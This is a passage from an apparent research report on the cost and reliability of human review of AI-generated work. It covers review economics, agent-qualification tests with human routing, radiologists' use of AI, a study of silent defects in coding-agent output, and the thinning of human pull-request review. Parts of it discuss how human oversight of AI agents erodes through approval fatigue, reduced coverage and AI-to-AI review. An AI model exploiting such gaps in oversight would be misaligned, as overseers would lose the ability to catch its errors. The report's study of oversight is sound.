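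Whoever sets the penalty for missed errors can also change how much human review is done. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) gives the example of American lawyers, who check AI-written briefs before filing because they stand to lose more by not checking. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that an AI invented, and some require them to certify their use of AI. Penalties like these can expand review even if the number of briefs and the accuracy of the software stay the same.

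The difficult part is estimating p for each item. *TAR on Social Media* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) tested technology-assisted review (TAR), which lawyers use in lawsuits to find relevant documents in very large collections. People label a small batch, a model learns from the labels and picks the next batch, and the cycle repeats. The paper simulated this on comments from Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site ASKfm. It counted the comments reviewed during training, plus the smallest number of further comments from the top of the model's ranking needed to bring the share of violations found to 80%. By this measure, TAR cut moderation costs by 20% to 55%. A team reading at random would have to review 92,590 of the 115,737 Wikipedia comments to find 80% of the violations.

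These savings are now mostly of historical interest, since they came from simple word-counting models. The simulation also used existing labels, treated every comment as equally quick to review, and assumed that the team would know when it had found 80% of the violations. A real team would have to label a random sample to find out. The 80% target is a staffing rule, and a fairly lenient one, because it allows a fifth of violations to be missed, and the number missed grows in proportion to volume.

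Software can also screen out bad items before an expert sees them. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) studies AI-written solutions to mathematical problems, where valid solutions are rare and experts lose time on invalid ones. Its filter looks for possible errors and then checks repeatedly whether each is real. When the filter was set to wrongly reject about 5% of valid solutions, it left experts 52% fewer invalid ones to read on a set of competition problems than a voting method did. The reduction was only 34% on research-level problems, which are harder and where an expert's time is presumably worth most.

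*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turns selective review into a test an organisation can run before deploying an AI agent. The organisation sets a reliability target, runs the agent on sample cases and tries different policies for sending cases to a person. It picks the cheapest policy that meets the target and, without changing it, checks it on cases not used to choose it. If no policy meets the target, the agent does not qualify.

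Chatrath and colleagues use a clinical audit as their worked example. An agent reads a patient's record, answers a question such as whether the patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and states how confident it is. The policy then determines which answers go to a clinician. They tested 16 systems on 750 cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 in 72.5%, but to qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. GPT-5.4 would therefore need 960 more reviews for every 10,000 audits, despite being slightly more accurate. An agent saves labour when its wrong answers can be told apart from its right ones, which an average accuracy score does not measure.

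The review shares look high for such a small improvement. If clinicians never made mistakes, correcting a random 13% of Sonnet 5's cases would lift it from 72.5% to 76% on average. The additional review presumably allows for clinicians' errors and the margin a policy needs to pass a statistical test. The method can replay saved runs under an assumed model of the human reviewer, so the percentages are estimates of how much review a deployment would need rather than records of clinicians at work. The 76% target is also modest for a medical audit.

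### When checking is the part that stays slow

Suppose a job takes 10 hours, 2 of which are checking. If AI does the other 8 hours' work instantly, the job still takes 2 hours and gets at most five times faster. Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law and use it to estimate what they gain from adding processors. If checking takes up a share s of the original time and AI makes everything else k times faster, then

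speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

which can never exceed 1/s. With s at 20%, making the rest of the job 10 times faster speeds up the whole by 3.6 times, and making it 100 times faster speeds it up by 4.8 times. If AI work needs more careful checking than a colleague's, and the 2 hours become 3, the limit drops from 5 to 3.3.

By the same arithmetic, someone who spends 20% of her time checking will spend 71% of it checking once the rest of the job is 10 times faster, and 96% once it is 100 times faster. If she fills the time she saves with more jobs, her hours of review rise almost fivefold in the second case, even though nobody has hired a reviewer.

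Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend this kind of reasoning to a whole economy. They give every task two costs, which in words are:

- cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)
- cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ expert's experience

A firm automates a task when automating it costs less than the human wage. It can afford to verify the result when verification costs less than the most it would pay for a check. Catalini and colleagues call the share of tasks that meet both conditions the *verifiable share*. Because computing power grows quickly and human time and experience do not, they expect machines to do more and more work that nobody can afford to check.

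Using more experienced reviewers may not make review cheaper. In the model by Catalini and colleagues, an expert with twice the experience takes half as long over a check, but if she earns two and a half times as much, each check costs 25% more. They call this "verification cost disease". They also expect a shortage of experts later, because people learn to judge work by doing the routine tasks that firms now automate.

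Catalini and colleagues think many firms will still deploy unchecked systems rather than employ more reviewers, because the firms keep the gains while other people bear part of the losses. In this report's terms, they predict that coverage will fall unless somebody makes firms pay for the errors.

The model is a framework without estimates, and some of its pessimistic conclusions follow from its definitions. Once software can perform a check, such as a unit test on code, Catalini and colleagues count that check as execution, not verification. The remaining verification is therefore slow and human by definition, though the amount of it could still shrink. Their cost to verify is also broader than the labour cost in the cost identity. It covers the whole period in which an error could stay hidden, so a decision that takes an hour to check may have a high cost to verify because its results take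 years to appear.

### An AI check before the human one

If human checking is the bottleneck, one response is to give reviewers an automated assessment to start from. Bhargava and colleagues propose that a journal's own AI tool write a report on each paper before any person reviews it. The paper's authors then answer the report or withdraw, and the reviewers receive the paper, the report and the answer. A bot that comments on a pull request before the maintainer opens it does a similar job.

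In their model, each reviewer's judgement of a paper's quality is a weighted average of her own reading and the AI report, with weight ω on the report. The variance of the editor's final estimate, which is its average squared error, is

ω²/θ_Z + (1 − ω)²/(m × θ_H × τ)

Here θ_Z is the quality of the AI report, θ_H is the quality of the human reviewers, m is the number of reviewers, and τ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the time each reviewer spends. Adding reviewers or hours shrinks only the second term, because the first is the AI's own error, which every reviewer has partly absorbed.

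In the paper's numerical example, three unaided reviewers give a variance of 0.476. The journal then drops one reviewer, splits the same total hours between the other two, and adds an AI report that is less reliable than any of the reviewers. If the two reviewers give the report a weight of 20%, the variance falls slightly, to 0.463. A fairly poor AI report can therefore make up for a missing reviewer when the total reviewing hours stay the same.

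Under Bhargava and colleagues' formula, the whole gain comes from the AI report, and dropping a reviewer reduces it, although they attribute part of the gain to the extra time each remaining reviewer gets. Two unaided reviewers with that extra time would give a variance of 0.598, and three reviewers with the AI report would give 0.385. A journal that wanted to save labour would do better to keep all three reviewers and reduce each one's hours. It could match its old accuracy with about 36% fewer reviewer hours, compared with 9% fewer if it used two reviewers.

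This depends heavily on reviewers not trusting the report too much. If the two reviewers gave it a weight of 60%, the variance would be 0.82, far worse than with no AI. In the model, the weight is also fixed and the report cannot bias reviewers in one direction. Gans (2026), in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, warns that reviewers may change what they investigate if they know which issues an AI report will cover, even when they see the report only after submitting their reviews. Bhargava and colleagues themselves call for experiments before anyone settles on a workflow.

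The value of two checks in a row depends on whether they miss the same errors. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the important figure for the second check is its miss rate on the errors that got past the first. Suppose an AI check misses 30% of errors and a human reviewer working alone misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, only 6% of errors get past both. But if the errors the AI misses are also hard for people to catch, and the reviewer misses 60% of them, then 18% get past both. That is barely better than the 20% the reviewer misses alone, and a company that cut review time because of the AI check would let more errors through than before.

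Adding more AI checks may not solve this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. It found that about 21% of criticisms overlapped between AI reviewers, compared with 3% between human reviewers and 5% between a human and an AI. This suggests that one AI reviewer adds a new perspective to a human panel and a third adds much less, although reviewers who make the same criticisms don't necessarily make the same mistakes.

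### Can an organisation have both the savings and the oversight?

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that for many of the tasks now proposed for AI, people cannot check the output and still save effort. Their subject is policing, where general-purpose AI models may summarise evidence or assess risk. They accept that people can oversee a narrow tool that produces, say, a risk score, because the person adds context that the tool lacks. But to find a mistake in a fluent written analysis, the reviewer must either already know the correct analysis, which makes the AI redundant, or work it out herself, which repeats the job the AI was supposed to save her.

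This argument rests on strong assumptions, as a simple formula shows. Let c be the share of items people check, and r the time it takes to check an item properly divided by the time it takes to do the work from scratch. Ignoring the cost of the AI itself, the share of labour saved is 1 − c × r. Relins and Birks describe the case where people check everything and checking takes as long as doing the work, so c and r are both 1 and nothing is saved. The saving is 70% if people check every item but checking takes only 30% as long as doing the work, or if checking takes as long as doing the work but people need to check only 30% of items.

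The best reply to Relins and Birks is therefore that people can oversee a system without redoing every case. In the clinical audit, Sonnet 5 qualified with a person reviewing about 30% of cases. Even if clinicians had repeated the audit from the beginning for each case they reviewed, they would not have had to audit the other 70%.

But the reply works only where an organisation can find out which cases are safe to skip. The audit had a short list of possible verdicts and reference answers to score them against. Relins and Birks say that open-ended police work has no agreed standard of correctness, so nobody can measure whether an agent's confidence is a guide to its accuracy. They also doubt that quick checks are good enough, citing research in which AI-written code that passed its unit tests was still often unfit for use. They don't accept that a police force can safely set aside its "low-stakes"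 outputs, because a supervisor may later rely on a routine summary when deciding whether to escalate a safeguarding concern. An officer who checks such a summary for omissions has to read the original report, which may be most of the work the summary was meant to save.

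## Experiments on how reviewers use time and respond to load

The cost identity uses a single value for minutes per item, and the escaped-error formula uses a single detection rate, d. In experiments, both vary with how much time people have, how often they encounter errors and what software shows them.

### Work that fills the time available

Psychologists began to test Parkinson's claim about time in the 1960s. Elliot Aronson, a social psychologist at the University of Texas, ran the best-known experiment and published it with Harold Gerard in 1966. According to TIME, he split student volunteers into two groups and gave one group 5 minutes and the other 15 to prepare a talk on smoking. Both groups then prepared a similar talk with no time limit. The first group again took about 5 minutes, while the second took 8 minutes on average.

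The second talk is more interesting because the students had no set period to fill. They seem to have learned from the first task how long such a job takes. Aronson concluded that once work has expanded, "it continues to require more time". If reviewers behave the same way, a team that learns the job in a slack month will keep some of its slow pace in a busy one. But TIME does not report whether the students who took longer gave better talks. This matters a lot for review, because the extra minutes might be wasted or might make the review more thorough.

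A competing explanation is that people treat a time limit as a goal. Locke's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a 1967 paper with J. F. Bryan titled *Parkinson's law as a goal-setting phenomenon*. On this view, people take a 15-minute limit as a hint about how much effort the job deserves, and pace themselves to match. Spare time would then slow people down only if they had no other goal. A reviewer with a free afternoon and a target of 30 posts an hour should keep her usual pace, whereas plain Parkinson's law predicts that she will slow down. Aronson's second task fits the goal-setting view quite well, because the limit was gone but the students could still have had the old goal in mind.

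*Timeless Demonstrations of Parkinson's First Law* (1999) came much closer to review work. According to the paper, nobody had yet demonstrated the law in individuals without some artifact, meaning a feature of the experiment that could produce the result by itself. The undergraduate subjects expected to judge four sets of face photographs against a subjective criterion. Before the third set, the experimenters told some of them that there would be no fourth. These students spent longer on the third set than the control group did. Two exact replications and one with a changed procedure gave the same result.

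A platform that automates part of its queue does something similar to its reviewers. Minutes per post may rise afterwards because the software took the easier posts, as in the earlier example, or because reviewers have less to do and slow down. The platform's time records would look the same in both cases. The platform could distinguish them by giving the same sample of posts to reviewers with full queues and reviewers with short ones. None of these experiments tests Parkinson's other claim, that the number of staff grows regardless of the amount of work.

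### Rare errors

In visual search tasks, people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. It can occur even if everyone is trying hard. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, use a standard rule for how a radiologist decides, and the same rule works for any reviewer. She acts when

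odds that something is wrong > cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss

The odds that an item is wrong depend on what the reviewer sees in it and on how often items are wrong in general. If errors become rarer, she needs stronger evidence before she rejects an item.

The table shows this for a hypothetical reviewer who considers a missed error ten times as bad as a wrong rejection. In this example, the strength of the signs of trouble in an item follows a bell curve, and the curve for faulty items sits two standard deviations above the curve for sound ones. "Evidence needed" is how many times more likely those signs must be in a faulty item than in a sound one. Each review costs $1.33, as on the invented platform.

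| Share of items with an error | Evidence needed to reject | Errors caught | Sound items rejected | Review cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85% | 17% | $16 |
| 2% | 4.9 | 58% | 4% | $115 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 44% | 2% | $302 |

The reviewer's eyesight and diligence are the same in every row. When errors become ten times rarer, the cost of catching one rises 19-fold. If she had kept catching 85% of errors, it would have risen tenfold, to $156. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they leave out a second reason for misses. Someone who has found nothing in the last fifty items may stop looking sooner.

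### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people as they each completed six short Python tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code failed the automated checks and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, its code passed the checks but contained a "silent defect", such as a missed requirement. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

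Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the study has results, or 39%. Their average confidence was only slightly lower when they failed to fix the defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of those 43 tasks.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but in 23 of these they took only a generic step, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, which was to total a member's charges, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing the code on a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but testing it on a cancelled charge would not. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could expose the defect, but in five of those they looked at it and did not see what it meant.

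Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The five-minute difference doesn't measure the extra time needed to find a defect, because it includes time spent repairing the code, which only people who had found a defect needed to do. It also doesn't show that requiring everyone to spend 10.8 minutes would improve reviews. Participants who caught defects spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed them, so at least part of the extra time was probably spent reading or thinking.

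A single success by the agent may also have been enough to relax participants in the study. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. But only six people were in the second group, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. Over the whole study, participants caught about 39% of silent defects before they had seen a visible failure and 40% after.

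The agent's first attempt was also wrong in two tasks out of three, and participants learned after the first three tasks how they had done. A developer whose agent is wrong once in fifty tasks has far less reason to be suspicious. On the other hand, the participants were students and young adults working on small exercises that some of them considered low-stakes. The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, so the overall 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted.

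Specialists supervising real work also miss errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three scientific experiments that a person ran with a team of AI agents. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the subordinate agents' errors. These shares are not comparable with the 39%, because the agents also corrected themselves and each other, and some errors may never have reached the person.

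### Radiologists with an AI's opinion

*Automation bias* means accepting a machine's output too readily or, more precisely, giving its information too much weight relative to one's own. The largest experiment here found that radiologists did the opposite, giving the AI's information too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and their co-authors recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's estimated probability of each disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The researchers scored them against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

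The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The radiologists did move their estimates toward the AI's predictions. Their diagnoses improved when the AI was very confident and got worse when it was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI never had, made the radiologists more accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine two opinions:

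log(odds after seeing the AI) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + g × log(odds from one's own reading)

Someone who combines the two correctly has b and g both equal to 1, and counts only what the AI's evidence adds to her own. If b is larger than g, she shows automation bias, and if it is smaller, *automation neglect*. The radiologists showed neglect. They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of theirs, although both were based on the same image.

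Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance of disease at 80%, which is odds of 4 to 1. The AI reports evidence that would multiply the odds by four, but it is reacting to the same shadow, so the chance is still 80%. If she counts the AI's evidence in full, her odds become 16 to 1, or 94%. If she gives it half the weight it would deserve on its own, they become 8 to 1, or 89%, which is still too high.

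In the model, double counting can make the AI harmful, but neglect alone cannot, since even a little weight on useful evidence helps. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend sending most cases either to the AI or to an unaided radiologist, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's answer, unless training can fix these mistakes. This is a problem for employers who see a person with an AI tool as the safe middle option.

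The experiment is strong on incentives and numbers but rather old. A registration of the trial, *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, 2023), dates it to January to May 2022, and the AI was an academic model from 2019. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a newer experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation, also found automation neglect.

The programmers trusted the machine too much and the radiologists trusted it too little, likely in part because of what each had to do to accept its answer. A radiologist had to enter her own probability for each disease, so she had to form an opinion. A programmer received a finished file that had passed its checks, and could accept it by moving on. Most review jobs, in which a person approves a pull request or upholds a removal, are more like the programmer's.

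### Whether AI makes checking faster

Reading times in the radiology experiment were similar with and without the AI. This is a little surprising, because most of the participants worked for companies that paid them per piece, so reading faster would have raised their hourly earnings.

Other studies of radiologists found different effects on reading time. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* describes a trial of four commercial tools that saved some radiologists 6 to 17 seconds per X-ray, but accuracy did not improve and false positives increased. In a study of lung scans covered in AuntMinnie's *AI boosts lung nodule detection but doesn't reduce interpretation time*, radiologists found more nodules that needed attention but did not necessarily finish sooner. The largest saving came from a tool that drafts the report. It cut interpretation time by about a quarter,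 according to Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025), and some of that was presumably writing time.

Staffing estimates need figures from ordinary hospital work, such as those from Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. AuntMinnie reports that the median reporting time for a chest CT scan there fell from 21.3 minutes to 18.2 after the hospital introduced an AI tool, based on 39,323 scans from a year before and a year after. At 21,000 scans a year, that would save about 1,100 hours, in line with the study's estimate of half a full-time post. But reporting time for emergency scans rose by 7.1%. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes at the hospital that year.

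An AI opinion can shorten a check, but it can also lengthen it, because the reviewer must read the opinion and, if she disagrees, rule it out. A false alarm takes time that she would not have spent without the tool. Whether a tool saves labour therefore depends partly on how often it is wrong in the queue where it is used, which an average over all scans may not show.

### Months and years

Most of these experiments last a few hours, and researchers control conditions that an employer would normally set. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), for example, 12 employees of a technology company judged whether an AI agent had completed its tasks correctly. They had a soft limit of five minutes per task, and the experimenter reminded them if they overran. Given Aronson's result, the limit may have influenced how long they thought a check should take. The participants in all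 these studies were volunteers or hired for the purpose, and no manager hired or dismissed anyone because of their performance.

None of the experiments tested load by giving some reviewers a longer queue than others and comparing what they missed. The closest evidence comes from interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held with 12 regular AI users before their main study. Several described checking less when they were in a hurry, and one said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless". This makes it plausible that reviewers miss more under load, but doesn't show how much more.

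The best evidence on reliance over longer periods comes from a hospital system. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans while the hospitals introduced an AI tool that flags blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Over a similar number of cases, that means many fewer disagreements to resolve.

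The drop might mean that radiologists had learned when the AI was right, or that they had stopped checking it carefully. Agreement rates cannot distinguish the two. Diagnostic speed stayed stable, which is some evidence that they were still checking carefully. Patient mortality did not change either, but most misses would not show up in mortality figures. The number of scans rose by 16% while each radiologist's monthly volume nearly doubled, which suggests that fewer radiologists were sharing the work, a change that no laboratory experiment could have detected.

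Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, expect the careless explanation to prevail in work with AI agents. They argue that an agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. The user gets used to approving, which they call "approval fatigue". In their account, because she no longer does the task herself, she loses track of what the agent is doing and gradually loses the skill to judge it. The better the agent works, the less practice she gets, so she is least prepared when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in factories and other automated plants in 1983, and called it an irony of automation.

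Mitchell and colleagues cite a large body of research, but their paper is a position paper, and much of the evidence is about automation in general or is self-reported. The coding experiment only partly fits their argument. Participants with more experience of AI agents were no better at finding defects, so using agents a lot had not made them good supervisors. If heavy use had eroded their skills, one might expect them to do worse. They did not do measurably worse, but with only 36 participants, the experiment could easily have missed such an effect.

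Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, adding deliberate pauses to the software and giving people time to practise the underlying work. All three take paid time away from clearing the queue, so they lower the productive hours per person in the cost identity. If the argument is right, an employer would be paying more per reviewed item to stop d from falling.

### How much detection an hour buys

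In the coding study, how people checked seems to have mattered more than whether they checked. Those who used only generic checks fixed at most two silent defects in total, so spending more hours on the same checks would have helped very little. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely than before to do extra checks, but they aimed their checks better and understood what the checks showed better. Practice may explain part of the gain. If time per task stayed about the same, they fixed nearly twice as many silent defects per hour, and feedback is cheap compared with hiring.

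Skill also affects the cost per defect. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. If both took equally long, a company would need 3.4 hours of a beginner's time to fix as many defects as an advanced programmer fixes in one hour. The advanced programmer could earn three times as much and still be cheaper per defect. In the earlier example, by contrast, a more experienced reviewer made each check more expensive. The ratio is very uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

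A low detection rate can lead an organisation to do more review or less, depending on how it decides what to review. If d is 39%, as with the silent defects, rather than the 80% assumed in the earlier examples, an organisation that limits the number of escaped errors needs about twice as many reviews, provided it has that many items. An organisation that reviews an item only when the check pays for itself will do fewer. With a $1.33 review and a $1,000 error, the chance of an error at which review becomes worthwhile rises from 0.17% to 0.34%, so the organisation stops reviewing items whose chance of an error is between those two figures.

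## Records of code review in companies and repositories

GitHub and similar sites keep a time-stamped record of every pull request, comment and approval, so researchers can follow real review work for years instead of the few hours of a typical experiment. But an approval leaves the same record whether the reviewer read every line or none, and the record doesn't show how many hours reviewers worked.

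### From inspection meetings to pull requests

Formal code review dates to 1976, when Michael Fagan described how IBM inspected code. A team planned the inspection, went through an overview, prepared, met to inspect the code, sent it back for rework and followed up. According to Monperrus in *The End of Code Review*, this took up to 3% of a project's total effort, which was considered a lot. Companies and open-source projects later adopted a lighter process, in which one or two people review a small change when it suits them and comment through a web tool. The current form of this process is the pull request.

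Lighter review may have ended up taking more time. Monperrus, a software researcher at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, puts reviewing at 10–15% of working hours in large organisations, or 4 to 6 hours of a 40-hour week. He credits the range to a 2018 case study at Google, which predates AI agents. The estimate is rough and second-hand, and Monperrus wants to abolish most human review. It also can't be compared directly with the 3%, which is a share of something else. Still, an increase would not be surprising, because a manager can see an inspection meeting on the calendar and cancel it, while pull requests arrive all day and each takes only a few minutes.

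Review also acquired purposes beyond Fagan's aim of reducing errors. When Bacchelli and Bird studied Microsoft in 2013, finding defects was still a main motive, but most comments were about style, small improvements or what the author had intended. A 2015 paper, also about Microsoft, claimed that code reviews "do not find bugs", at least not deep logical ones, and that they mainly spread knowledge and keep code maintainable. In open-source projects, review is also how outsiders get their code in. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) notes that they usually cannot change the repository directly, and that the growing number of open pull requests strains the maintainers who must decide on them. Security is now another purpose, and in regulated industries a named person may have to answer for a change. Each of these purposes is a reason to keep human reviewers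 even if the code contains fewer bugs.

### A company that set out to double its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (PRs) each engineer merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 PRs from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 PRs a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

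To estimate how much of this came from AI, they compared each developer's output before and after first using the tools with colleagues' output in the same month. The comparison works only if both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Output was flat before people adopted AI, which supports this assumption but doesn't prove it. Adoption raised output by about 12% at first, and the gain grew as developers used the tools more. The main estimate for April 2026 is an increase of 46%. It is more certain that AI raised output than by how much, because the estimate of the immediate effect varies considerably with the statistical method.

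The evidence on review is weaker because it consists of trends at a single company, with no comparison. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of PRs grew 3.1 times and the reviewer pool grew 1.5 times, so He and colleagues conclude that load per reviewer roughly doubled. They divide the number of PRs by the number of reviewers, counting PRs that no person reviewed. The table recalculates load in other ways, assuming that the percentages apply to the same two periods as the volume figures.

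| Pull requests | Share before | Share in April 2026 | Growth in number | Growth per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 3.1× | 2.1× |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% | 2.4× | 1.6× |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Silent approval only | 50% | 50% | 3.1× | 2.1× |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 9× | – |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% | 14× | – |

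Review load therefore grew by a factor of 2.1 or 1.6, or hardly at all, depending on what counts as review. The records of individual reviewers are consistent with the lower rows of the table. The median reviewer commented on about three PRs a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

None of these figures is in hours, so estimating reviewers' hours requires guessing how long reviews take. If a review with comments takes 30 minutes and a silent approval takes 3, each reviewer's hours rose by about 22%. If a silent approval takes 15 minutes instead, they rose by about 49%. Both estimates assume one reviewer per PR and no change in the time per review. The second assumption is doubtful because the median PR grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which would take longer to review unless the reviewer skimmed.

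The company didn't hold coverage fixed or expand its review staff much. Since total PRs grew by a factor of 3.1 and PRs per active developer by a factor of 2.1, the number of active developers must have grown by a factor of about 1.5, the same as the reviewer pool. The pool may have grown simply because the company had more developers. This looks more like the fixed-budget case, where volume rises and coverage and depth fall, than like Parkinson's account, in which officials multiply whether or not there is any work.

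In 2025, the time within which 90% of merged PRs were finished rose to about 66 hours, then fell. For PRs that received written comments from a person, it rose from about 63 hours to 114 and was still about 73 in 2026. The overall time fell because the company sent a smaller share of PRs through careful human review and, late in the period, began to let software approve some of them, not because reviewers had caught up.

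Developers do not seem to have approved AI-written code more readily than other code. He and colleagues compared PRs by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, PRs with the company's AI label received 9% more human comments than others and took 20% longer to merge after the first human review. Labelled and unlabelled PRs were about equally likely to receive a human review, so the fall in coverage was not confined to labelled code. But the company applied the label itself, and labelled PRs may have differed from others in ways other than size.

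The company was close to a best case for AI coding because it had many new repositories and no cap on tool budgets. By April 2026, it was spending $856 a month per developer on one tool, Anthropic's Claude Code, or about $19 per PR. He and colleagues do not estimate the cost of reviewers' time, so their data cannot show whether human review became cheaper or more expensive per PR.

### What a steady revert rate can show

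At this company, the share of PRs that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly while human review thinned out. One might expect that share to rise if careless review let bad code through. He and colleagues treat the fall as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out slower damage.

If the share of changes that are reverted holds steady while volume triples, the number of reverts also roughly triples. That would satisfy an organisation that limits its error rate, but not one that limits the number of escaped errors. Revert counts also exclude faults that developers haven't noticed and some that never lead to a revert, such as code that is hard to change later.

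They may also repair faulty code instead of undoing it, especially when an AI agent can write the repair in minutes. At April 2026 levels of AI use, bug fixes per developer had grown an estimated 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all PRs. Without the company's issue tracker, nobody can tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones. He and his colleagues checked what developers opened in the two weeks after merging an AI-labelled PR, and found that bug fixes and new features increased by almost the same amount. That is mildly reassuring, although the test could not link a fix to the code that needed it.

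AI-labelled PRs were 6.7 percentage points less likely than other PRs to revert earlier changes. This does not mean that people were less likely to revert AI-written code afterwards.

More fundamentally, reverts may not measure what human review mainly provides. If the Microsoft research is right, reviewers rarely caught serious bugs, and the main benefit was that more than one person understood the code. A company could lose that benefit completely and see no change in its revert rate for quite some time.

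### Where review expanded instead

A larger sample of companies shows human reviewers doing more. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard analysed work records from over 700 companies, covering 2021 to March 2026. After companies introduced AI agents, the number of PRs rose by 23% and the share of employees who review code rose by 14%, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. Comments per PR rose by 35%, and the share of PRs in which reviewers demanded changes nearly doubled. The average time to merge rose by 49%, from 7.03 days to 10.48 according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*.

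Chen and Stratton could not link AI to any significant change in total employment. If employment stayed the same, PRs per reviewer rose by only about 8%. The increases in PRs and in comments per PR together imply about 66% more comments. AI agents wrote 23.3% of review comments, so people must have written at least a quarter more than before. In this sample, the number of reviewers and the depth of review both seem to have grown, and the burden fell on submitters, who waited longer.

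The contrast with the company He and colleagues studied is probably due to the amount of extra work. A company can handle 23% more PRs by asking more people to review and letting the queue lengthen a bit, but it can't easily handle three times as many that way. If this is the reason, the 700 companies may only be at an earlier stage, and their coverage could fall once agents write most of their code. As of March 2026, agents accounted for 10.8% of their PRs, compared with about 90% at the company with the mandate. This comparison is rough because the two studies may define AI authorship differently.

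### Public repositories

In open-source software, the trend in human coverage depends on whether one counts pull requests (PRs), people or projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined over 2,000 repositories belonging to AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of PRs that showed no sign of AI, the same as before coding agents were in use. For PRs with traces of AI, the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%.

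Raida and Hou, researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology, sorted 25,264 agent-written PRs from mid-2025 by who had worked on them. In 78.9% of cases, a single developer reviewed, fixed and merged the code, according to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026). These PRs count as reviewed, but nobody else on the project learns what is in them, and the reviewer may well be checking work she asked for herself.

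Agents also review each other's code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) counted 47,259 pairings in which one AI product reviewed a pull request that a different one had written. In the most common pairing, with 18,114 cases, OpenAI's Codex wrote the pull request and GitHub's Copilot reviewed it.

In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied how code review changes when AI is used. They divided the history of 207 GitHub projects, with 1.02 million reviewed pull requests, into three eras. The first ended when a project first used a language model as a reviewer, and the second when it first used an AI agent, which can also run tools and look up other parts of the code. They then grouped the projects by how quickly each adopted AI review.

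| How projects adopted AI review | Share of projects | PRs with an agent reviewer, agent era | Days per 1,000 changed lines, before AI | Same, agent era |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually | 46% | 36% | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Quickly, starting with language models | 22% | 93% | 5.4 | 5.3 (not a significant change) |
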